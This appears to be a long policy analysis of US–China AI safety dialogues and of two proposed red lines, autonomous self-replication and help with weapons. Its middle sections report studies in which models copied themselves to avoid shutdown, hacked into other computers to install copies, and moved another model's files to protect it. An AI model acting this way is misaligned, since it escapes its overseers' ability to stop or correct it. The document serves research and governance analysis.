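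The Shanghai dialogue provides better evidence. On 24 July 2025, during the dialogue, the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen spoke of developing a governance framework for AI and that the guests praised Shanghai's progress. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology and told him that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised specific dangers, but neither meeting's readout mentions any. Hinton was also in the city for the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event, so he might have met both men without IDAIS.

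Ya-Qin Zhang made a stronger claim after Venice, saying that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as references in writing policies and regulations. He is well placed to know, but he is also one of the founders, and FAR.AI's account of his remarks identifies no policy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements, a more modest effect that is easy to confirm.

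The wording of later Chinese documents is at best weak evidence that the London meeting influenced them. In July 2026, three months after the meeting, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) warned that advances in frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure. The timing fits, but "critical infrastructure" is a standard term. Chinese officials could also have worried about AI hacking without the London meeting, because the systems' abilities were public knowledge by then.

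### The Zhipu example

The case with the most specific people and dates is that of Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the red lines in Beijing in March 2024, and two months later the company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Companies that signed the commitments promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to explain how they would keep their models below them. Public statements on extreme risks by leaders of Chinese AI companies were fairly rare at the time, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Topics for Track IIs*, so Zhang's signature was notable in itself.

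The sequence is what one would expect if the dialogue had influenced Zhang. After publicly accepting limits in March, he would have found it awkward to refuse a milder promise in May, and meeting foreign scientists may have made the idea of accepting limits more familiar. But he may already have cared about safety and would then have signed both anyway. Zhipu also had a commercial reason to join, since the commitments put it alongside OpenAI, Google and other leading companies.

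Comparing Zhipu with other companies weakens the case that IDAIS led it to sign the Seoul commitments. ByteDance's head of research signed the red lines at the same Beijing meeting, yet ByteDance did not sign in Seoul. Most of the 16 companies that did had nobody who signed the red lines in Beijing. The British and South Korean governments organised the commitments, which let each company choose its own thresholds and did not adopt the five red lines. IDAIS may have made Zhipu somewhat more likely to sign, but it was probably not decisive. Even if IDAIS did persuade Zhipu to sign, the commitments were voluntary, and showing that Zhipu's conduct changed would require evidence that it built or released a model differently.

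### The missing American response

None of the five meetings took place in the United States, and there is no known American counterpart to the briefings in Beijing and Shanghai. The closest match in American policy came from the same Seoul summit, ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, where the United States joined 26 other governments and the European Union in agreeing to develop shared thresholds for unacceptable AI risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. China did not sign. Concordia AI had cited the Beijing red lines at the summit as a model for international agreement. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies with risk thresholds in 2023, so American officials could have taken the idea from American companies instead.

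The Venice signatories praised an official US–China meeting on AI held in Geneva that May, according to Fortune (2024), so the two governments had begun to talk before the scientists asked them to prepare jointly for emergencies. In Congress, one senator has hosted a public discussion with American and Chinese AI scientists, including Max Tegmark of MIT, who signed the Oxford and Shanghai statements. The senator told the audience that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the existential threat from AI.

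### Doubts about the dialogues

Critics can object that the organisers choose people who already agree. A scientist who thinks extreme risks are far-fetched has little reason to spend three days drafting a warning about them. Wen Gao, who briefed the Politburo on AI and considered human-level systems a distant prospect, signed none of the first four statements. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what most AI scientists in either country believe.

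The statements did reveal the views of a few important people. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2024 that for most of the previous five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists shared Western fears of catastrophe. When Yao signed a statement containing the word "existential" in 2023, foreign governments learned that at least one of China's most respected scientists shared those fears, though they learned less from his fourth and fifth signatures.

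Another problem is that most accounts of the dialogues' influence come from people involved in them. Zhang helped found the series. Concordia AI's chief executive and the Carnegie Endowment's president have signed statements from the dialogues, and Saad Siddiqui, who led the comparison of American and Chinese documents described earlier, works for the Safe AI Forum. Heide, who runs the forum, co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which calls such meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks. Readers should discount these insiders' judgements of how much the meetings mattered, much as historians discount Millionshchikov's report on Pugwash. Their involvement is no reason to reject the facts they report, and the Shanghai government independently confirmed Hinton's meeting with Chen.

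The suspicion that Chinese signatories serve state diplomacy is harder to settle. Several work for state-funded institutions, and Fu Ying spent her career as a diplomat. China's government benefits from looking like a responsible power, particularly when Washington seems uninterested. In his speech to the 2025 Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang called for AI to be an international public good. This sounds like the Venice statement, but Li wanted developing countries to share in the technology, while the scientists wanted countries to share the work of making it safe.

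The Chinese scientists endorsed compulsory registration, foreign-backed audits of national rules, and research that would let other states check China's claims, which is the best evidence against a purely diplomatic explanation. Beijing dislikes transparency in arms control, so it is unlikely to have chosen these as talking points, though it may have tolerated them because they were only recommendations. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that exchanges led by scientists can depoliticise discussions of safety, while talks between states cannot. That is too optimistic if it means that scientists leave politics behind, given how closely Moscow and Beijing controlled their Pugwash delegations. Officials in Beijing listen to the Chinese signatories because of their ties to the government, which also make them suspect in Washington.

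### Two broader scientific texts

Outside IDAIS, Chinese and Western scientists also work together on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and the available safeguards. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel (International AI Safety Report, 2026). Yao and Zhang also advised on it. The report does not recommend particular policies, which makes it less useful as a source of red lines, but its wider membership makes it harder to dismiss as the work of a small circle of worried scientists.

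Official backing has not guaranteed it attention. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the organisers confined discussion of the new report to a back room, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

Singapore's government has instead asked scientists to agree on research. Its conference in April 2025 drew people from OpenAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua (SCAI, 2025). The resulting Singapore Consensus set priorities such as better tests for dangerous behaviour and thresholds for deciding when to intervene (Euronews, 2025). Xue Lan told Euronews that rival governments don't want nuclear accidents in each other's countries either.

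A second conference followed in May 2026. Contributors to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came from Fudan and Zhejiang universities and from Huawei, a company under heavy American sanctions. The aim was to persuade governments and companies to spend more on safety research. Governments can agree to that without giving up any system they want to build, which probably helps explain why Singapore can attract people who would not sign a statement of red lines.

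Many of the same people take part in all three projects. Lu Chaochao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed in Venice and Shanghai and attended the 2025 conference in Singapore, and Xudong Pan of Fudan signed in Shanghai and contributed to the 2026 Consensus. If a Chinese or American official adopts one of their ideas, it may be impossible to tell which meeting it came from.

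## The proposed red line on autonomous replication

In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed one of the meeting's red lines. They had told two systems to copy themselves, and both had succeeded. There is no public record of a response from the American or Chinese government, and other researchers doubted that the result mattered much. One reason is that the scientists in Beijing had not agreed how to tell whether a system had crossed the red line.

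Autonomous replication means an AI system copying itself and keeping the copies running without human approval or help. Such a system would be hard to stop because someone would have to find and disable every copy. Researchers worried about this well before IDAIS. Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* traces the concern to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which called for strict controls on systems designed to copy or improve themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the principles.

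### What would count as crossing it

The key phrases in the Beijing statement are "should be able to" and "without explicit human approval and assistance". IDAIS applied these phrases to exact copies and to new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

The phrase "able to" makes the red line a limit on ability rather than conduct. Stuart Russell has also argued for forbidding attempts at replication, even failed ones, because they indicate "unacceptable intent". A ban on attempts alone would cover a system that tried and failed to copy itself, but not one that could copy itself and never tried.

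The red line is harder to apply when a human orders the copying. If a researcher tells a system to copy itself and it does so without help, the researcher has approved the copy but hasn't assisted. The Beijing wording requires both approval and assistance, so on a strict reading the system has crossed the line. Most people would probably object that a system following orders hasn't escaped anyone's control.

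"Assistance" is vague too. Researchers who run these tests always provide something, such as a computer, login details or the software that lets a model type commands. If all of that counts as help, no laboratory test can show that a system has crossed the line. It is also unclear whether success in a laboratory should count as crossing it, since on the open internet a system would have to pay for computers, pass identity checks and avoid notice.

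The red line's wording about new systems matters less for now. Hintze (2026) found in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that small language models can reproduce in several ways, such as by training a "child" model on their own output. This is still technically and economically infeasible for large models, so the main tests have focused on copying existing files.

### The Fudan study and its critics

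In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two models that anyone can download, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. In each trial they told a system to make a running copy of itself on the same computer and then left it alone. A copy counted if it had the same functions as the original, ran separately and kept running. Alibaba's model succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Meta's in five, and neither refused in any trial. In three trials Meta's model did not work out what a copy needed, and in one failed trial a system shut itself down by mistake.

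The team also reported that a system had copied itself to avoid shutdown. This is less alarming than it sounds, because they had set the shutdown signal to trigger an instruction to replicate.

Three months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 32 systems. Each had to copy itself into a separate environment, using login details the team supplied. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials, including one small enough to run on a personal computer, and the best succeeded 70 percent of the time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own, more capable models failed at parts of the task. The Fudan team argued that the companies had not drawn out their models' full abilities, whereas Fudan's software made each model plan several steps ahead. Fudan's task may also have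 been easier.

This time the team described systems that copied themselves without being told to, after noticing during an unrelated task that people planned to shut them down. That would cross the red line on almost any reading, although it happened in a scenario the researchers had built for the purpose.

In a discussion of *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one critic described the task as copying a working set-up to another folder on the same computer "with a bit of tinkering". Another pointed out that somebody could pack a language model into an ordinary computer virus and call the result self-replicating AI, so copying alone can't be what makes a system dangerous. A longer critique on the forum, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, compared the study with the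 stricter definition used by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's definition requires a system to earn money and buy its own computing power, which Fudan's systems did not do. The critique still concluded that the study had plausibly shown that the systems crossed the red line.

The critics were probably right that these systems posed little danger. But the Beijing wording does not require a system to earn money or evade detection, so Fudan's claim is correct on a literal reading, though the scientists in Beijing may have meant something more demanding.

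### Newer tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the separate skills that replication requires. Its test suite, RepliBench, covers obtaining a model's files and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

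UK AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to. It had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts. It also defines self-replication as copying without an explicit prompt, so most of Fudan's successes would not qualify.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an American safety organisation, combined the steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told models to break into a second computer and start a working copy of a model there. The table shows some of their results.

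| Model | What it copied | Refusals | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model | 0 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model | 46 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 77 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 11 of 59 | 33% |

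Qwen3.5-122B, an Alibaba model, took full control of the target in 64 percent of the runs it did not refuse, but found the files it needed to copy in only 26 percent. Some copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, a single instruction produced a chain of three copies, on computers in three countries, in under three hours. Companies have since released stronger models, which would presumably do better.

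Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate in the table, but its result may not count under the Beijing wording. Claude's files stay on Anthropic's servers, so it installed an Alibaba model, which is not a copy of Opus and probably not a system of similar ability. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself, so its 33 percent success rate is more relevant.

Refusals raise a similar problem, because GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33 to 15 percent if they count as failures. They should count as failures if the red line limits conduct, since a model that refuses has behaved well. They should not if it limits ability, because users can easily remove refusals that the developer trained in, particularly from open-weight models.

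Security specialists doubted that the results would carry over to real networks. The target computers had deliberate flaws and no defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert on offensive hacking, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" (Futurism, *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). Jeff Watkins, an executive at a technology consultancy, told Live Science that the most powerful models need too many resources to copy themselves this way, and that criminals using AI are a more urgent worry (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*).

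However, a low success rate may be less reassuring than it seems. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers released an AI-driven worm into an isolated network. Individual attacks were prone to failure, but copies of the worm kept retrying difficult targets until an attack worked.

There is less evidence on whether models would copy anything unprompted. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a Berkeley experiment in which a model moved another model's files to a different server without being told to protect it. But it also reports a Google DeepMind finding that earlier results of this sort came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the goal.

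### What the two governments did

The Fudan announcement did not lead to anything like the immediate shutdown that the IDAIS scientists had recommended in 2023. The Fudan team was still experimenting with both models three months later. No government could have shut down every copy, because developers around the world had already downloaded the models.

The scientists had presented the red line to senior Chinese officials, so ignorance of it probably doesn't explain Beijing's silence. The officials may have read the study and thought it unimportant, as the critics did, or discussed it in private.

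The Fudan team's account of the reception mentions concern from an adviser to the British prime minister, discussions with Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the Paris summit, and a good deal of press coverage. It lists no response from Washington or Beijing. The account is promotional and not very careful. It wrongly dates the Beijing statement to 2023 and presents a French research centre as France's official AI safety institute. But a team this keen to show its influence would probably have mentioned a response from its own government.

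The most relevant official wording predates the study. In the Seoul agreement on risk thresholds, the United States and other countries recognised that severe risks could come from "autonomous replication and adaptation" without "explicit human approval or permission" ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024). China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives replication as one example of a risk for which countries might set shared thresholds.

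The scientists influenced at most a few words of the Seoul statement. It shares the phrase "explicit human approval" with the Beijing statement, which is some evidence of borrowing. However, "autonomous replication and adaptation" was already METR's term, and companies had been testing for it since 2023, so ministers did not need IDAIS to learn of the danger. They also left out the Beijing statement's word "assistance" and referred to a system's "capability or propensity".

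Chinese officials have come closer to the other half of the Beijing red line, which covers AI systems that improve themselves. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a September 2026 text in which China's main AI standards body described a trend towards "recursive self-improvement". By then this was a common worry among AI researchers everywhere, so the text is weak evidence that the 2024 Beijing statement had any influence. No American or Chinese law is known to forbid autonomous replication by name.

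### Company and laboratory thresholds

Leading American companies have moved away from treating replication as a red line. Anthropic's original safety policy made replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. As Air and colleagues recount, the company downgraded it in 2024 to a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 removed it from that set of thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the risks it tracks to those it researches, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release.

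Models were getting much better at replication during the same period, so the thresholds may have become inconvenient. There is also a reasonable argument for dropping them. A system that can copy itself is dangerous only if it also tries to escape, finds resources and avoids shutdown, so a company might do better to measure those things directly. METR judged in August 2025 that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through rogue replication, according to *Resource acquisition*, an online reference entry.

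In China, by contrast, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with Concordia AI for managing frontier risks in July 2025, the same month it helped host IDAIS. The framework sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports the laboratory's first results, covers self-replication as one of seven risk areas. According to its summary, most models were in the green zone for replication and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

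Within eight months, one Shanghai institution announced that two fairly weak models had crossed the red line, and another judged that newer models had not. The two institutions were evidently defining the red line differently.

The next edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), added a test in which a system faces repeated threats of termination. It assessed 13 models in all, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It defined self-replication as deploying a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision, which is a different condition from the absence of approval, permission or assistance.

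The framework is the most plausible institutional effect of this red line. Concordia AI's chief executive and Lu Chaochao, who co-wrote the 2026 edition, have both signed IDAIS statements. But the laboratory had other examples to follow. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the work builds on global best practice and notes that the laboratory used the British institute's evaluation software. The laboratory would probably have tested for replication without the dialogues, though they may have encouraged it to think in terms of red lines.

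There is also no evidence that the framework has changed what Chinese companies do. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. The Fudan work had a clearer effect on the dialogues, since its lead author, Xudong Pan, later signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025.

### One test, three verdicts

Suppose the United States and China have both promised that no AI system in their country will replicate autonomously. An American company then tells a model to copy itself to another computer inside a sealed laboratory, and the model does so without further help. After the company publishes the result, Chinese officials ask whether the United States has broken its promise.

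A lawyer who reads the promise as a limit on ability says it was broken, because the model can plainly copy itself. Another lawyer, who reads it as a limit on conduct, says it wasn't, because the company ordered the copy and kept it in the laboratory. A security engineer thinks the promise concerns systems that could survive and spread in the real world, and says the test can't show whether this model could, because the laboratory provided a free computer and nobody was trying to stop the model.

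If the two governments agreed to ban the ability to replicate, both would be in breach on the day they signed, because models from Meta and Alibaba passed tests like this in 2024. To comply, they would have to restrict models that companies already sell and people have already downloaded. In the earlier calculation, the gain *G* from ignoring the promise would be very large.

The two governments would give up much less by making a promise about conduct, because neither wants AI systems to make unapproved copies of themselves. Violations would be hard to detect, however, because a company that found such a copy on its servers might keep quiet, and even its own government might not know. The governments would therefore need to require companies to report unapproved copies, and perhaps to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

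A model's real-world ability is the best guide to the danger but the hardest to write into an agreement. A realistic test would resemble a rehearsal for a cyberattack, so neither government would want to show the other how well its models had done. Each would also be tempted to set the threshold just above what its own best model can do.

The two sides would need to agree in advance on which meaning to use, and preferably on a test for it. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. They also suggest sharing techniques that stop a system replicating without approval, if these reveal no secrets. The Shanghai laboratory already runs British software on American models, so the technical obstacles to a common test are probably smaller than the political ones.

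## The proposed red line on help with weapons

Another Beijing red line forbids AI systems that substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. AI companies have changed their products far more because of this danger than because of replication. But the leading American companies had set limits before the Beijing meeting, and they tightened their safeguards because of worrying results in their own tests.

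### Why both governments could accept it

Accepting this red line would commit the United States and China to little that they have not already agreed to. Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in 2004 both voted for a UN Security Council resolution that requires every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Neither government gains anything from letting a terrorist use AI to build a weapon, and an epidemic that began in one country would soon reach the other.

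States gain more from crossing the line (*G* in the earlier calculation) than other users do. Read literally, the Beijing wording would stop American and Chinese nuclear laboratories from using AI to design warheads, which neither government is likely to accept. No treaty bans cyber weapons, and both countries hack foreign networks. A workable agreement would probably cover only non-state groups, which the IDAIS scientists emphasized in London in 2026.

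### How researchers measure uplift

Weapons uplift is how much an AI system adds to a person's ability to make or use a weapon, compared with the tools available without it. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who could have read it themselves. Much of the early evidence came from exams. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But an exam can't show whether an untrained person would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or handle the equipment properly.

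Uplift trials are designed like randomized medical trials. Researchers recruit people with similar skills, split them at random into two groups and give both the same tasks. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can also use AI. Ideally, the graders do not know who had AI. The uplift is the AI group's success rate divided by the control group's, so if 30 of 100 people succeed with AI and 20 of 100 without it, the uplift is 1.5. When few people succeed in either group, chance can easily create or hide an uplift of that size.

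The most informative trial would have volunteers try to make a real weapon. That would be unethical, so researchers use harmless substitutes or ask for written plans. The International AI Safety Report warns that even publishing such research could breach national security law or a treaty, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

### What the trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI help for novices in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. The researchers used a harmless virus and taught nobody the techniques. The 77 people in the AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the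 safety filters off. Four of them (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people in the control group (6.6 percent).

AI therefore made no measurable difference to the main result, but the trial could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further through most of the tasks. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated an uplift of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. A value below 1 would mean that AI hindered people. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

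Some readers concluded that practical skill was the main barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and chat logs. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with passing a planning step that required only a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 succeeded in the lab. Bad advice from the models was partly to blame. Newer models no longer make the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

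Studies of on-screen work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for on-screen tasks than for laboratory work.

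There is less public evidence on trained scientists. In an April 2026 trial, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked the plans for 18 errors, each enough to make the procedure fail. Plans written with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for an earlier model, and were significantly better than plans written with the internet alone. None of the plans was complete, and each group had only six to 12 members.

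Two months later, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with five teams, and all their plans still had critical gaps. A separate exercise on protecting crops from disease was more worrying. Two of the three teams of general biologists using the model outperformed all three teams that included a specialist. This suggests that the model can replace some rare expertise, but the exercise doesn't measure uplift because every team had AI.

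Uplift may raise the danger by less than its size suggests, because an attacker faces other obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The Beijing statement set no numerical threshold for "substantially". Models had probably crossed the red line by mid-2025 judging by the on-screen results, but probably not judging by the laboratory results.

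### What made companies act

Anthropic switched on stricter weapons safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It added filters to block help with certain weapons tasks and improved security against theft of the model. The company had not established that Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but the model had performed so much better in tests than its predecessor that Anthropic "could not rule out the need". Several companies took similar precautions that year for the same reason, according to the International AI Safety Report.

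The timing suggests that test results were the main reason for stricter safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy already tied safeguards to dangerous abilities, and the company applied the stricter ones when a model came close to the threshold. The US government's order on testing came in June 2026, a year too late to be the cause. Companies also had reason to fear blame and lawsuits after an attack, whether or not scientists had drawn a red line. That motive is hard to trace because companies rarely publish their legal advice. By 2026 Anthropic was checking its models against a compliance framework as well as its voluntary policy, so legal duties had probably begun to influence its decisions too.

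Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known biological or chemical weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The company treats Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower threshold. It judged the model to fall short of the higher one, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

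It therefore released the model to the public as Fable 5, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) passing almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August 2026 the company narrowed the filter, which cut diverted requests by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. These restrictions are good evidence of changed conduct, because the company was turning away customers who would have paid for the model.

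The Beijing scientists' red line was that no AI system should provide this much help. Anthropic treats this level of help as a threshold, and sells a system that could provide it while trying to stop customers from getting it.

A company can also drop safeguards it adopted voluntarily. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. Anthropic blocked them, but she points out that no law required it to. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, argue that AI companies usually notice serious risks long before governments do but have often stopped short of restricting their own valuable models.

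### Chinese standards and companies

In September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, China's main AI standards body published its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and tells developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training. The Chinese drafters probably took this phrase from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, directly or through other documents, rather than from the scientists, although the timing is consistent with the scientists' influence. The executive order used the same four verbs in the same sequence, and the Beijing statement did not.

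There is less evidence that conduct has changed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory included biological and chemical risks in its 2025 tests, and could not rule out that most models had passed its early-warning level. But the laboratory has no power over what companies release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial by only one company, Anthropic. It lists none by DeepSeek or Zhipu, the two Chinese companies it assessed, but they were not unusual in lacking one in mid-2025, since it also lists none by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. There is still no well-documented case of a Chinese company holding back a model because tests showed that it could help somebody make a weapon.

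### The Nuclear Threat Initiative statement

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has brought some of the IDAIS scientists together with biologists. The signatories of its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* include Bengio, Yao, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Harvard geneticist George Church and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University's biosafety centre. Four of the 43 listed signatories work at Chinese institutions.

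The statement warns that AI could make it easier for malicious people to build a biological weapon and could help them design pathogens worse than any in nature. The signatories thought designing such pathogens with AI might be possible within a few years. They called on governments, companies and others to develop "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches", but they did not set a red line or a threshold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further by proposing a ban on AI-made biological weapons.

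The statement is too general for anyone to violate, so it is hard to credit it with any particular rule or safeguard. It shows that Chinese and Western experts describe the biological danger in the same terms. Employees of Anthropic and of Twist Bioscience, a maker of synthetic DNA, also signed, and both companies can act without waiting for a government. But Anthropic's own test results explain what it did much better than the statement does.

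### States and cyber tools

A company's safeguards limit its customers more than they limit states. Anthropic admits that a determined, well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. In its August 2026 account of those safeguards, the company also cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. Governments may not need to steal models from companies on their own territory. The filters are most useful against amateurs, who would have the most trouble carrying out a plan.

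Cyber tools are even harder to cover with a red line, because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Anthropic's approach is to restrict who gets them. It sold Fable 5 to the public with cyber safeguards and gave Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic ran the scheme "in collaboration with the US government". This may be a sensible way to protect American power grids and hospitals, but officials in Beijing could easily see it as the US government deciding who gets the world's best hacking tool.

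Each government also wants to be able to attack the other's networks, so *G* is large for any limit that covers its own agencies. A promise that no AI system will help with cyberattacks would fail at once. The two governments might still agree to keep the strongest tools from criminals, to share warnings or not to attack hospitals.

### Fu Ying, Bengio and open models

In February 2025, less than a year after both had signed the Beijing red lines, Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio disagreed on a panel in Paris, just before the AI summit, about whether companies should let anyone download their models. According to BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu argued that open models give people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that the secrecy of the big technology companies makes people nervous. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models,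 but conceded that it was easier to spot safety problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT.

*Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by Tsinghua CISS, where Fu works, records the same concession from Bengio. It also records one from Fu, who called open source beneficial "despite its risks". She was also defending an approach that suits China's AI industry, since Chinese companies make many of the best open models.

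On weapons, Bengio has the better argument. If researchers discover that an open model gives good advice on making a pathogen, its developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded or stop them from removing the safeguards. Fu's complaint about secrecy is still fair. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for much about its closed models, including its judgement, made "with some uncertainty", that the later Mythos 5.1 does not cross the higher weapons threshold. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed that decision and called for independent risk assessments.

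Open models also change the baseline for measuring uplift. Reflection AI, an American company, released its first open model, Beam, in November 2026. It compared Beam with models that people could already download and concluded that the release would add no material risk. On a molecular biology test, Beam scored 48.5 percent, well above the company's 33 percent benchmark for human experts. But the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max had both scored about 59 percent, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

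This reasoning makes sense for a single release, because a terrorist turned away by Reflection could download Kimi K3 instead. But it allows the danger to grow without limit over many releases. Suppose each new open model provides 10 percent more help than the last. Every developer could call its own addition immaterial, but after ten releases, the newest model would provide 2.6 times as much help as the original. Anthropic avoids this problem by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023. A US–China agreement would also need a fixed baseline, or each country could use the other's open models to justify releasing its own.

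The London scientists' proposal to remove dangerous biological knowledge from training data could satisfy both Fu and Bengio if it worked, since people could still inspect and improve the models. Reflection filtered some harmful content out of its training data but postponed filtering for specific dangers until future models.

### How it compares with the red line on replication

The weapons red line is better defined than the one on autonomous replication in one respect, because governments have spent decades agreeing on what counts as a biological or chemical weapon. There is no agreement on whether a copy made in a laboratory on a researcher's orders counts as autonomous replication. The weakness of the weapons red line is the word "substantially". Two governments could define it by choosing a number and a baseline, but they would first have to decide whether the red line applies to their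 own armed forces.

Replication is easier to measure than help with weapons. Researchers can tell a model to copy itself, check whether the copy works and repeat the test dozens of times. Hong and colleagues needed 153 people for eight weeks to run their uplift trial, and published the results six months later, after companies had released better models. But an uplift trial comes closer than the replication tests to measuring what people fear, because it tests what a person can do with a model.

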